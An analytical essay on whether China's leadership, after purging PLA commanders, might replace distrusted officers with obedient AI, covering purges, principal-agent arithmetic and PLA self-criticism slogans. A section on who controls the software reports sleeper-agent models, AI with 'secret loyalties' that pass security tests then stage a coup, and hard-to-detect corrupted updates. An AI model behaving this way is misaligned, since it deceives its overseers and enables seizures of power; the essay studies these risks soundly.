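# Obedient machines as substitutes for distrusted officers in authoritarian militaries

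## The claim and the Chinese military setting

The substitution thesis is the claim that a regime that distrusts its officers will replace them with machines. An officer has discretion to interpret, adapt, delay or refuse an order, whereas a machine is supposed to carry out the top leadership's intent as expressed in its orders. Analysts now apply the thesis mainly to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, because Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, has removed much of the PLA's high command while it has been buying more military AI.

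Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, uses the name "substitution thesis" for an argument that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul made in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. Drawing on thousands of PLA procurement requests, they concluded, among other things, that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. This is a cautious version of the claim, because the officer keeps his post and formally makes the decision, while the software gathers information or proposes options. Lim links the purges and the AI drive more closely, calling them "two expressions of a single problem", but he doubts that the machines can deliver what Xi seems to want and found almost no support for substitution in the PLA's own newspaper.

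The rival claim, the reluctance thesis, is that a party intent on control will hesitate to delegate decisions to machines. A ruling party cannot interrogate, transfer or imprison a program as it can a general, and its leaders may not understand why the program chose as it did. The engineers who build the system and the units that feed it data gain influence over its output, so the party has to watch them too. If the system acts within seconds on a false reading, the leadership has no time to stop it. If the thesis is right, distrust of officers is one case of a wider unwillingness to delegate decisions, and the party will buy AI that informs the leadership but does not make the decisions.

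Both theses start from the same distrust of officers but predict opposite behavior. There is much recent evidence of this distrust in China, including the purges, but it cannot decide between the theses because it supports a premise they share. The way the PLA designs, buys and writes about its machines can distinguish them.

### A party's army

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party and does not belong to the Chinese state. John Culver, a former CIA analyst of the Chinese military, lists this first among the things to know about the PLA in Culver, Czin and Hass (2026), *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs, commands the force. Formally, the Party and the state each have a commission, but the two normally have the same members. Since 2017 the CMC has had seven seats, for the chairman, two vice chairmen and four other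 members. The Joint Staff Department, which is under the CMC, carries out its operational orders and oversees the networks for command, communications and intelligence, as Yang (2026) explains in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*.

The Chairman Responsibility System, a rule in the state constitution since 1982, gives the chairman the final say on everything the commission does. Xi's predecessors left much of the daily business to the uniformed vice chairmen, but Xi has enforced the rule. Lim describes the system as channeling operational authority through Xi and his personal staff, and reports that disciplinary regulations the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn officers against implementing it incompletely.

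At lower levels, the Party controls the army through people. A political commissar serves beside each unit's commander with equal standing, and both sit on a Party committee that makes the important decisions collectively. In an emergency the commander may act alone and answer to the committee afterwards. These arrangements matter for both theses because they mean that a PLA commander's discretion is already narrow on paper, and that the Party has customarily dealt with an officer it distrusts by putting a second officer next to him.

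Intelligentization is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and support. Chinese military writing describes it as the third stage of modernization, after mechanization (tanks, ships, aircraft) and informatization (sensors and digital networks). Xi called for faster progress on it at the 2017 Party Congress, six years before the current run of purges began. The program therefore cannot have started as a response to the purges, though they may since have changed what the leadership wants from it.

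### The purges, 2023–2026

Xi began his first campaign against senior military corruption shortly after he took power in late 2012, targeting two retired generals who had been the PLA's most senior uniformed officers. The present wave began in 2023 with the leadership of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the defense minister, Li Shangfu. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Miao Hua, who had run its Political Work Department. Xi has dismissed 53 percent of the most senior generals and admirals, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Culver quoted in April 2026. Two former defense ministers received suspended death sentences in May, according to Reuters' *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes two generals* (2026).

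On 24 January 2026 the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left at work only one of the six men Xi had appointed to serve under him on the commission in 2022: Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and, by Lim's account, has never commanded troops in the field. Beijing did not remove the two generals from the state commission until 28 August. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that their removal left two active members of the original seven. Five seats were then empty, one vice chairman's and all four ordinary members'. On 21 September the Politburo approved the expulsion of both generals from the Party.

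Several analysts had expected the autumn meeting of the Party's Central Committee to fill the vacancies on the Central Military Commission (CMC). Yang wrote in February that Xi would soon have to restaff the high command, and Lim pointed out in August that a single meeting would be enough to do so. The meeting ran from 26 to 29 October. According to the official communiqué, Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions of Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli and 14 others whose cases the CMC had reviewed. It also raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo and set the next Party Congress for the second half of 2027. The communiqué contains no appointment to the CMC.

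No report of a new member had appeared by early December 2026, and on the public record the CMC still consists of Xi and Zhang Shengmin. The last direct confirmation of Zhang's post came on 3 November, when Xinhua's *Senior Chinese military official meets Russian defense minister* (2026) gave his title as vice chairman.

Xi has begun rebuilding the ranks below the commission. In July he promoted two officers to full general, one of whom, Zhang Shuguang, took over the military's anti-corruption body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers of the October meeting used insignia and seating to identify the new heads of the theater commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. In August, acting or unconfirmed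 officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership positions have a permanent holder.

Why Xi has left the commission so small is open to interpretation. Hung Yao-nan, a political scientist at Tamkang University in Taiwan, does not think Xi lacks candidates. In remarks that 詹 (2026), in *習近平大權恐生變？*, reported on the closing day of the October meeting, Hung interpreted the empty seats as the Chairman Responsibility System put into practice, with a collective body turning into one where the chairman decides alone. Lim allows for this, but also for the possibility that Xi accepts the damage to readiness for the sake of political reliability. The 2027 congress would in any case be the regular occasion for naming a new commission,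 so Xi may just be waiting for it. The vacancies at the top of the PLA are not evidence that machines will replace generals, and if Hung is right, Xi has found a way to take discretion away from generals without using technology.

### Doubting competence and doubting loyalty

A ruler can distrust an officer because he doubts the officer's competence or because he thinks the officer may put other interests ahead of the ruler's. Writing on the PLA often doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The Party has an old phrase, "red and expert", for officers who are both loyal and competent. Yang argues that officers who fully combine these qualities are uncommon because professional habits conflict with unreserved personal loyalty, and expects Xi to favor loyalty when he has to choose.

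The official case against Zhang and Liu is mostly about loyalty and money. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two had formed "self-serving cliques", had been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and had taken huge bribes for help with promotions. It also mentions dereliction of duty, but nothing in it suggests that either man was a poor soldier. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) quotes a similar remark Xi had made in March, that no one in the military may harbor disloyalty to the Party.

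Culver and his Brookings colleague Jonathan Czin, another former CIA analyst, think corruption is more a justification for the purges than the reason for them. Culver thinks Xi is thinking of the Arab Spring, when the Egyptian military and others put their own interests above those of their political leaders. Czin adds that corruption is itself a form of disloyalty, because a corrupt officer has interests independent of the Party. He also believes the purges are about competence, because Xi is serious about having an army able to fight the United States. None of them claims to know, and Culver warns against anyone who has high confidence on the subject.

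Whether or not Xi removed Zhang and Liu because he doubted their loyalty, their removal fairly clearly worsened the army's shortage of competence. Yang describes both as seasoned professionals with combat experience, in an army that last fought a war in 1979. The substitution thesis could therefore hold for either of two reasons. The leadership might turn to AI because it has fewer able commanders than before, whatever it thinks of their loyalty. This explanation needs no theory of authoritarian rule, since any army short of experienced staff might buy planning software. Alternatively, the leadership might be attracted by AI's obedience, because a machine will not form a clique.

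### What a machine might replace

Much also depends on which part of an officer's work the machine takes over. An officer gives advice, makes decisions and executes orders, and a machine may do only one of these.

A decision-support system can do part of a staff officer's advisory work, such as estimating how many ships a landing needs or drafting three ways of breaking a blockade. This helps a loyal but inexperienced commander. It does little about a disloyal one, who can ignore the advice or, worse for the ruler, benefit from it. If the recommendations also go to Beijing, leaders there can compare them with what the officer did. They can then use the system to supervise the officer, but they have not replaced him.

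Replacing the decision means that software chooses the course of action and subordinate units act on it without a commander's approval. The two theses conflict most directly in this case. An autonomous weapon instead replaces execution. Once someone activates it, it selects and engages targets without further human action, which removes the crew that might hesitate or refuse. It also takes over part of the decision, the choice of target, but a human still decides whether to launch it.

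The distinction between advising and deciding is clear on paper but can be lost in practice. A commander with two minutes to act and a single recommendation on his screen still formally decides. Whether he has a real choice depends on whether he can see the alternatives, whether he has time to reject the recommendation, and what happens to him if he rejects it and turns out to be wrong. The last condition may matter most in an army whose officers have watched their superiors disappear.

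### Four questions for each case

The evidence on the PLA is of very different kinds, from newspaper commentary to purchase orders, and foreign analysts frequently supply the connecting argument themselves. Four questions help to keep apart what Chinese sources state and what outsiders infer:

1. Does a Chinese source name a weakness in officers?
2. Does it offer AI as help?
3. Does it offer AI as a replacement?
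4. Does it give loyalty or political control as the reason?

Direct Chinese support for the substitution thesis, as a claim about authoritarian rule, requires a yes to both the third and fourth questions. An article that says commanders misjudge fast-moving situations and recommends software to assist them would get yes, yes, no and no. It would be evidence of doubt about commanders' competence and of a conventional remedy. A design for drones that attack on their own when jamming cuts the radio link would get a yes on replacement, but for a technical reason that applies to any army.

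A no to the fourth question is weaker evidence than a yes would be. The CMC controls the PLA's newspaper, and an author there could hardly write that the chairman wants machines because he cannot rely on his generals. Official statements discuss disloyalty openly, as the September statement on Zhang and Liu shows, but they might not mention it as a reason for wanting obedient machines. Leaders who planned to replace officers with machines would have good reason not to tell those officers, so silence is consistent both with having such a plan and with never having considered one.

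## Why a ruler who distrusts officers might prefer machines

The substitution thesis rests on an argument about rulers in general, not only China's. A ruler cannot fight a war or put down a riot by himself, so he depends on officers to carry out his orders. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the ruler) relies on agents who know things he doesn't and may want things he doesn't. An officer may misunderstand an order, do as little as he can get away with, or refuse because he thinks the order is criminal. In the worst case, he uses his troops to try to overthrow the ruler.

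Rulers who distrust their officers usually have them watched, which takes money and time. Each political commissar in the PLA adds a salary to a command, and the Party committee has to wait for his opinion whenever it decides something. The commissar also has a career and friends that could affect his loyalty, so somebody has to watch him too.

A machine appears to avoid all this because it has no career, faction or conscience. If software passes the order down and a drone carries it out, the ruler no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do that work. He has to trust fewer people, since officers who have no part in an order can't bungle or betray it.

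### From crowd control to command

Writers on military robots began making this argument around 2015, mostly when considering domestic repression. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a December 2015 speech that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann 2016) quotes the remark in a passage on how autocrats might use drones against their own populations.

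Heather Roff, who studies the ethics and politics of autonomous weapons, set out this reasoning in a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She started from selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which holds that a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition". These are the supporters he needs, drawn from a larger group with some say in who rules. A dictator has to share money and status with the people who carry out violence for him, because they could stop. Roff pointed out that an autonomous weapon needs no pay. With enough such weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity, a leader could intimidate his coalition instead of rewarding it.

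She anticipated the objection that every regime needs institutions staffed by people. She answered that all past systems of oppression relied on human beings, who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so the past is a poor guide to a system that doesn't. She granted that people might still rise up, and that much would depend on a regime's money and technology. She was writing about police, militias and mercenaries, and did not discuss officers commanding troops in a war.

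Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised the comparison between regimes the same year in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a focus on wealthy democracies might miss important trends. In one sentence of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he claims that autocracies find it attractive to hand some military decisions to algorithms and rely less on humans to fight, because they "do not trust their people in the first place". This goes further than Roff, since it concerns war and covers decisions as well as violence. But Horowitz supports the claim only with a reference to another of his own essays, and he says democracies have a motive too, which is to put fewer soldiers at risk. He adds that rich countries with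 small populations, such as Australia and Canada, want machines because recruits are scarce.

Later writers on advanced AI have taken the argument further. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government: they can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government that antagonizes them or stand aside while others do it. Automation weakens both. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that a leader whose soldiers and officials are all AI systems loyal to him alone needs no human supporters, and can eventually dispense even with those who helped him take power. Both works warn about what AI would make possible, and neither reports on a regime that is doing it.

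A ruler might also prefer machines for reasons unrelated to loyalty. In remarks published in 2024, Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, said that autonomous weapons are very cheap and would therefore suit a country with weak human capital, plenty of money and access to a supply chain. He thought this described wealthy autocracies better than democracies. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote something similar about China's officer corps.

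Much of the loyalty argument concerns repression and does not carry over easily to war. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann note that autocrats have often failed to suppress their populations because large numbers of troops would not fire on fellow citizens. When troops face a crowd, their task is simple, and the ruler's main risk is that they will refuse. Far more can go wrong against a capable enemy, and a good commander is valuable partly because he notices when the plan no longer fits the situation. The argument is therefore strongest for internal security and weaker when analysts apply it to PLA commanders.

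### Do autocracies buy more drones?

If distrust draws rulers to machines, autocracies should acquire them more eagerly than democracies. Political scientists have tested a related claim using armed drones, which are widespread enough to compare across countries. In 2016 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that autocratic leaders were especially likely to seek them. But *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) reported that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programs, and suggested that each had its own incentives. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022), which covered 1994 to 2019, found that regime type had no significant effect until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones.

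This is weak support for the thesis. Autocrats also distrusted their armies before 2010, so distrust alone does not easily explain an effect that appears only afterwards. A change in the market might explain it, because China and Israel had become major drone exporters by 2016, and some autocracies may have found a willing seller.

Democracies also have strong reasons to buy drones, so a purchase does not show that a government distrusts its officers. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig 2012) argues that the interests and norms that scholars credit with making democracies peaceful also make unmanned systems especially appealing to them. Most armed drones in these years were also remotely piloted, so a person still flew the aircraft on orders from a chain of officers. The data can therefore show which regimes wanted to keep pilots out of the cockpit, but they provide very little evidence about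 which regimes wanted to remove officers from the chain of command.

### An example with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on each of its assumptions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If an order passes through four officers, and each carries it out as the ruler meant with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives all four is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In this example, a chain of machines carries the order out with probability 0.99. The officers lose almost a fifth of the orders through occasional mistakes, even though none of them is disloyal.

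Now suppose that some orders are wrong, in the sense that the ruler himself would withdraw them if he knew what his officers know. Officers repair half of these, and the machine repairs none. Count one unit whenever the right thing happens and nothing otherwise, and let *q* be the share of orders that are wrong. The average value of an order is then:

- through officers: 0.8145 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q*
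- through the machine: 0.99 × (1 − *q*)

The officers do better than the machine only if *q*, the share of orders that are bad, is more than about 26 percent. That is a high share, so the machine looks like the better choice. But this result depends heavily on the officers being mediocre. If each of them gets it right with probability 0.99, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. A ruler could therefore prefer the machine because he doubts his officers' competence, even if he trusts their loyalty, but better training would remove most of that reason.

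To add disloyalty to the example, suppose each order sent through officers carries a 0.001 chance of a revolt that would lose the ruler 100 units. This lowers the average value of each order by 0.1 units and raises the threshold from 26 percent to about 41 percent. With the better officers, the threshold rises from 6 percent to about 24 percent, so for a ruler who fears a capable army, most of the case for the machine comes from the fear of revolt.

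If the machine has the same 0.001 chance of being seized or corrupted, with the same loss of 100 units, the two risks cancel and the threshold returns to 26 percent.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Officers do better if the share of wrong orders exceeds |
|---|---|
| Four officers at 0.95 each | 26% |
| Four officers at 0.99 each | 6% |
| Officers at 0.95, with a risk of revolt | 41% |
| Officers at 0.99, with a risk of revolt | 24% |
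| Officers at 0.95, with a risk of revolt and an equal risk that someone seizes the machine | 26% |
| Officers at 0.95 who repair only one wrong order in ten, no risk of revolt or seizure | 64% |

The ruler doesn't know *q* and has to estimate it. A ruler who has removed the generals most able to contradict him may well estimate it too low. The substitution thesis is about what rulers prefer, so it could be right about a ruler even if the machine is a bad choice for him.

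### Who controls the software

A machine belongs to no faction, but the people who program, train and update it might. The ruler then depends on them as he did on his officers, and has the same reason to distrust them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could cement his power with an army and police force of drones and robots designed for total loyalty. It also warns that an automated military could make coups more likely. An enemy state, people at the companies that build the force, or someone already in political office might take control of it.

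The takeover can be hidden. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalties" for AI systems that seem to serve their official purpose while covertly advancing the interests of whoever built the loyalty in. Its example is a military robot that passes its security tests and carries out a coup after deployment. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them.

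A ruler who replaces officers with machines also depends on the people who understand and check those machines. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) cites a finding from the economics of technology that when machines replace some human jobs, they create others and make the human work that complements them more important. Horowitz expects much the same in armies, which will need to recruit and promote people who understand both military operations and how particular AI systems behave, and will need others to check that the systems are reliable. Such people are scarce, which gives them leverage over the ruler.

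The usual reply to concerns about disloyal engineers is that there are far fewer of them than officers. A ruler who can't watch ten thousand officers may be able to watch two hundred engineers, who work in a few buildings, command no troops and leave digital records of what they do. He can also require cryptographic authorization for commands, so that an engineer who maintains a weapon can't order it to fire. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, and a dictator could do the same as easily as a democracy, for his own reasons.

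Machines leave a ruler with fewer people to watch, but an engineer who maintains them can have more power than an officer. A general who plots a coup has to recruit other officers, and each one he approaches may report him. An engineer who corrupts an update may need no accomplices, and his change can reach every machine that installs it. He wouldn't need the whole force, since Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. He is also harder to supervise. A commissar with no technical training can notice that a commander keeps dining with other commanders, but he can't see whether a model has a hidden instruction in it. Forethought thinks that detecting one could be very difficult even for specialists, especially if the developers are well ahead of the people who audit them.

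The worked example assumes that the machine removes the danger of revolt, but during any transition a ruler who automates one chain of command still has officers everywhere else in the army, some of them newly resentful. If the chance of revolt stays the same and the chance of seizure is added to it, officers do better than the machine whenever more than about 11 percent of orders are wrong. The machine improves a ruler's security only if he can control its makers better than he controlled his generals, and the general argument gives no reason to think he can.

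### One fault in every copy

Different officers make different mistakes. If a hundred units each receive a sound order through a chain like the one in the example, about 81 will carry it out and 19 won't, and the failures will probably be scattered. A hundred machines running the same software may all fail at once. With a success rate of 0.99, one machine might fail while the rest succeed. But if the machines share a flaw that some unusual circumstance exposes, all hundred might succeed 99 times in a hundred and all fail the other time. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the thresholds in the table don't change.

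A ruler fighting a war may care about more than the average outcome. Over a hundred sound orders, the machine's advantage is worth about 17.5 units. A 1 percent chance of total failure would cancel that advantage if the failure did about 1,750 units of additional damage, or seventeen and a half times the value of all hundred orders. Damage on that scale is absurd for a supply convoy but conceivable on the opening night of an invasion, particularly if the enemy has found the flaw and is waiting for the right moment to use it.

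Defenders of automation can answer that officers share faults too. They attend the same academies and learn the same doctrine, and if they all fear the ruler, they may all send him the same good news, which then becomes the machine's input. Once somebody finds an error in software, engineers can fix it in every copy. The ruler can also run several systems built separately, which makes a common failure less likely. But every extra supplier adds engineers he has to trust, so protecting against shared faults reduces the advantage that made machines attractive.

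### Useful disobedience

In the example, officers are valuable only because they correct wrong orders. This kind of disobedience serves the ruler. For instance, an officer told to cross a bridge that the enemy has just destroyed looks for another crossing.

Other disobedience serves the public at the ruler's expense. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and so probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The paper warns that AI systems with personal loyalties would remove this check. That would be a loss for the public, but the president who wanted the orders obeyed would not have seen it as one. Episodes like this give some rulers a reason to want obedient machines and citizens a reason to oppose them.

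The remaining objection from the ruler's own point of view is the destroyed bridge, and its weight depends on two assumptions. The first is that carrying out a wrong order is worth nothing. If it instead counts as a loss of one unit, because attacking the wrong ship is worse than attacking none, the threshold drops from 26 to about 15 percent. The second is that officers repair half of all wrong orders, which frightened officers won't do. If they repair only one in ten, the threshold rises to about 64 percent and human discretion hardly matters. A purge can therefore make substitution look better by making the remaining officers less willing to correct wrong orders. But it may also lead to more wrong orders, if fewer people dare to bring the ruler bad news, and that would weaken the case for machines.

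An officer can also keep his post but stop correcting mistakes. According to ChinaTalk's March 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz now sees more risk in generals who trust their dashboards too much than in killer drones.

Designers could build machines that check each order against current reports and send it back for confirmation when the two conflict. If the machine caught a quarter of the wrong orders, the threshold in the basic case would improve from 26 to about 41 percent. The ruler would still make the decision, but confirmation takes time and a working connection, and either may be lacking in a war. A machine that corrected orders on its own would need neither, but it would have the discretion that the ruler was trying to eliminate.

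### Why an autonomous weapon may not be an obedient one

Writers on authoritarian regimes and AI tend to conflate a system's autonomy, meaning how much it does without human input, with its obedience, meaning whether it does what the ruler wants. In his 2018 article, Horowitz distinguishes automated systems, which follow a series of pre-programmed steps, from autonomous systems, which have more latitude and pursue goals within set constraints. This latitude resembles an officer's discretion, so a ruler who dislikes discretion in officers has no obvious reason to want it in machines.

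Suppose a ruler orders autonomous drones to destroy the air-defense radars on a stretch of coast, and an hour later changes his mind because a ceasefire is near. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, he can't recall them. If one of the radars belongs to a neutral country, the drones' software determines whether they strike it. Even if the drones work as designed, they may start a war the ruler didn't want.

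*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that autonomous agents could undermine the regime or break its laws. Strong states have relied on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honor to motivate people, and these can motivate an algorithm only through simulation. A machine with a few fixed functions doesn't seem to need loyalty, since the ruler needs only its conduct, much as a lock keeps people out without being loyal to anyone. The lack of loyalty matters more in a machine with wide latitude, because loyalty helps guide an officer when his orders don't cover a situation, and designers have to work out in advance what will guide the machine. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. Forethought worries that the robots would sometimes carry out illegal orders, but the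 head of state would also have to worry that they would sometimes refuse.

A weapon that obeys whoever activates it also helps a disloyal commander, who no longer has to persuade his crews to join him. Roff's reasoning about dictators and their "fickle" enforcers applies equally to a general planning a coup. To prevent this, the leadership would have to keep the activation codes in the capital, and would then depend on its communications surviving the first hours of a war. This problem is most serious for a regime tempted to automate its nuclear forces.

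Remote control has clear advantages over autonomy for a ruler worried about loyalty. Horowitz and colleagues observed in 2016 that the regime's most loyal people can directly supervise drones from central locations, and that drones greatly reduce the number of troops the regime has to persuade. A reader commenting on Roff's post suggested that a few armed loyalists could likewise oversee many unarmed operators of riot-control robots, and that everything the operators did would leave a digital record. Some people still have to be trustworthy, but the ruler knows who they are and where they sit, and he can countermand an order while the aircraft is in flight.

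Outsiders can't easily tell whether a regime's drones are remotely piloted or autonomous. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, is remotely piloted, and Horowitz notes that an autonomous version would look the same because only the software would differ. A parade or photograph of a new Chinese drone therefore reveals little about how much control Beijing has delegated to it.

The weakness of remote control is that it depends on the link between the operator and the drone. Protesters in a city that the regime already controls are unlikely to jam that link, but a modern military would certainly try, and a drone that needs an operator is of little use without one. An army preparing to fight a modern military therefore has good reason to build autonomous weapons even if its leaders trust every officer. Leaders who don't trust their officers would probably keep control of the drones in the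 capital for as long as the link holds, and accept autonomy mainly where they expect to lose the link.

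## The PLA's complaints about its own commanders

Chinese military newspapers often criticize the army's officers and condense the criticism into numbered slogans that units study in political training. The slogan most relevant to the substitution thesis is the "five incapables" (五个不会). It is usually taken to mean that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, decide on an operation, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who believe this have a reason to want help from software, but they also have older remedies, such as training.

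Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer who served as an attaché in Beijing in the 1990s, traced the slogan in his 2019 testimony to a US congressional commission, *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities*. The earliest use he cites is from August 2015, in a military newspaper's review of an exercise. PLA Daily, the armed forces' main newspaper, spelled out the five failings on 13 October that year. It said that some commanders cannot do these things 离开了机关, "once away from their headquarters staff", a condition that Blasko's English summary omits. So part of the complaint is that commanders depend on their staffs. A decision-support system does some of a staff's work, and a commander who relied on one might be just as dependent as before.

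The verb in the five incapables, 不会, normally means not knowing how to do something, as when a person can't swim. PLA Daily uses other words for reluctance. In a separate complaint that Blasko cites, some commanders "do not dare" or are "not willing" to use the new types of forces under their command. The five incapables express doubt about competence, and nothing in the 2015 sentence suggests disloyalty.

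### Related slogans and how often they appear

Blasko identifies four other general slogans of this kind. The counts below come from Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, who searched PLA Daily through 2018.

| Slogan | In use from | Complaint | PLA Daily articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incompatibles (两个不相适应) | 2006 | The PLA's modernization and capabilities do not match the wars and missions it may face | 120 |
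| Two inabilities (两个能力不够) | 2013 (revived) | The PLA is not able enough to fight a modern war, nor its officers to command one | 169 |
| Two big gaps (两个差距很大) | 2013 | The PLA is far behind both China's security needs and the most advanced militaries | 78 |
| Three whethers (三个能不能) | 2014 | It is in doubt whether the PLA will keep to the Party's absolute leadership, whether it can win, and whether its commanders can lead in war | 27 |
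| Five incapables (五个不会) | 2015 | Some commanders lack five basic skills of command | 163 |

The total is 557, but an article that uses two slogans counts twice, so the number of articles is lower. The five incapables had the highest yearly rate, at about 41 articles, followed by the two inabilities at about 28. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), a shorter version of his testimony, Blasko calls the five incapables "probably the most important criticism of all".

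Only the "three whethers" slogan mentions loyalty, and it accounts for about 5 percent of the total. Blasko notes that its use grew every year for four years, which he thinks may reflect rising concern about the army's reliability. But it appears in only 27 articles, which is weak evidence of a trend. The slogan also lists loyalty and competence as separate worries and does not present one as the cause of the other.

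Blasko takes the slogans seriously because he thinks the PLA is addressing itself. It leaves them out of the defense white papers it writes for foreigners and rarely translates them. He says they praise units for progress while pressing them to do better, and he rejects the idea that they are meant to hide China's strength. He is also certain that Xi understands what they imply, since newspapers attribute many of them to Xi personally.

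A slogan meant to press officers to improve is a poor measure of how bad they are. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military found "genuine anxieties" in such self-criticism but also noted that the PLA uses the phrases to urge improvement campaigns. The report listed all five slogans as current that year. PLA Daily commentaries promoting the annual training orders for 2018 and 2019 both used the "five incapables." Editors have reason to repeat a phrase the chairman favors however many commanders it fits, so the constant repetition doesn't show, as Blasko infers, that the "some" in "some commanders" must mean too many.

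The demands on officers were also rising. When the PLA created its theater commands in 2016, a staff officer in the northern one complained that he and his comrades had been top officers in their old military region but were now elementary students of joint operations, in which the services fight together. They struggled because their leaders now wanted skills they had never learned, not because they had become worse officers.

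Some units also learned to supply the criticism their superiors wanted. By early 2015, PLA Daily was warning against the "problem show" (问题秀), in which a unit reports shortcomings, often the same ones as last time, to impress its superiors. Blasko himself later cautioned, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, that Chinese reports of weakness are subjective and that analysts should compare them with what the PLA does. The slogans are good evidence that the leadership wants more capable commanders, but much weaker evidence of how many fall short.

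### What software could do about four of the failings

Judging the situation (判断形势) is the task where software is most obviously useful. A program can combine reports from radars, satellites and drones on one map and estimate where an enemy force is heading. Its estimates are less reliable when the enemy feeds it false signals, and it may also be wrong about the PLA's own forces. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists falsified training certificates and fabricated maintenance records among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA in a war. A program that relied on those records would show a broken missile launcher as working.

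Deploying troops (摆兵布阵) involves a lot of calculation, including ranges, fuel, road capacity and loading times. The army's new combined-arms battalions can include units from up to ten branches, and Blasko reports that many of their commanders had not been formally trained in all of them. A former artilleryman could use software to work out how far his tanks can drive before they need fuel. Software might also have helped the battalion commander who lost a 2018 exercise with the PLA's newest tanks because, he said, his unit had studied only what older tanks could do. But someone has to enter the right data first. When the Rocket Force set up its first brigade for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, the missiles had not arrived and the brigade had no manuals, so it had to write its own teaching material.

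PLA Daily's phrase for deciding on an operation is 定下作战决心. The last word, 决心, can mean either "decision" or "resolve", and a commander may have trouble with either. If he can't think of a good plan, he could choose from several that a program drafts. If he has a plan but is afraid to commit to it, the program's recommendation might give him the courage, or at least something else to blame. He would still be responsible for the decision. A 2025 Chinese article that Lim cites in War on the Rocks argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

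Software would help least reliably with handling surprises (处置突发情况). It can react quickly to events its designers foresaw, such as a new target appearing within range. That would help the PLA, which Jones and colleagues think could have serious trouble with targets that aren't in the plan. But a commander is needed most for surprises the designers didn't foresee. Faster software also wouldn't settle disagreements between a commander and a political commissar, who share command. Jones and colleagues warn that the two may disagree in combat and that sharing command could slow the response.

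### Understanding higher intent

In listing the remaining failing, not understanding higher intent (不会理解上级意图), PLA Daily is asking for officers who can use discretion well, whereas the substitution thesis predicts a regime that wants to take discretion away. This failing seems to fit the thesis best because the appeal of an obedient machine is that it carries out central intent, but an officer needs to understand intent mostly when he can't simply follow the order. Suppose a battalion has orders to hold a hill overlooking a beach where other troops will land, and during the night the landing moves ten kilometers up the coast. The commander PLA Daily is complaining about knows only his order, so he stays on the hill. One who understands the order's purpose asks for new orders or, if the radio is dead, moves to protect the new beach.

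Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a 2025 study from a Berlin research institute, finds that PLA doctrine prescribes this model, but that Xi's centralized decision-making and insistence on strict Party discipline conflict with it. Jones and colleagues also list mission command among the PLA's likely wartime weaknesses. An officer who has learned that unauthorized initiative is dangerous has little reason to practice reading his superiors' intent, and better software won't change that, because he is still safer doing exactly what the order says.

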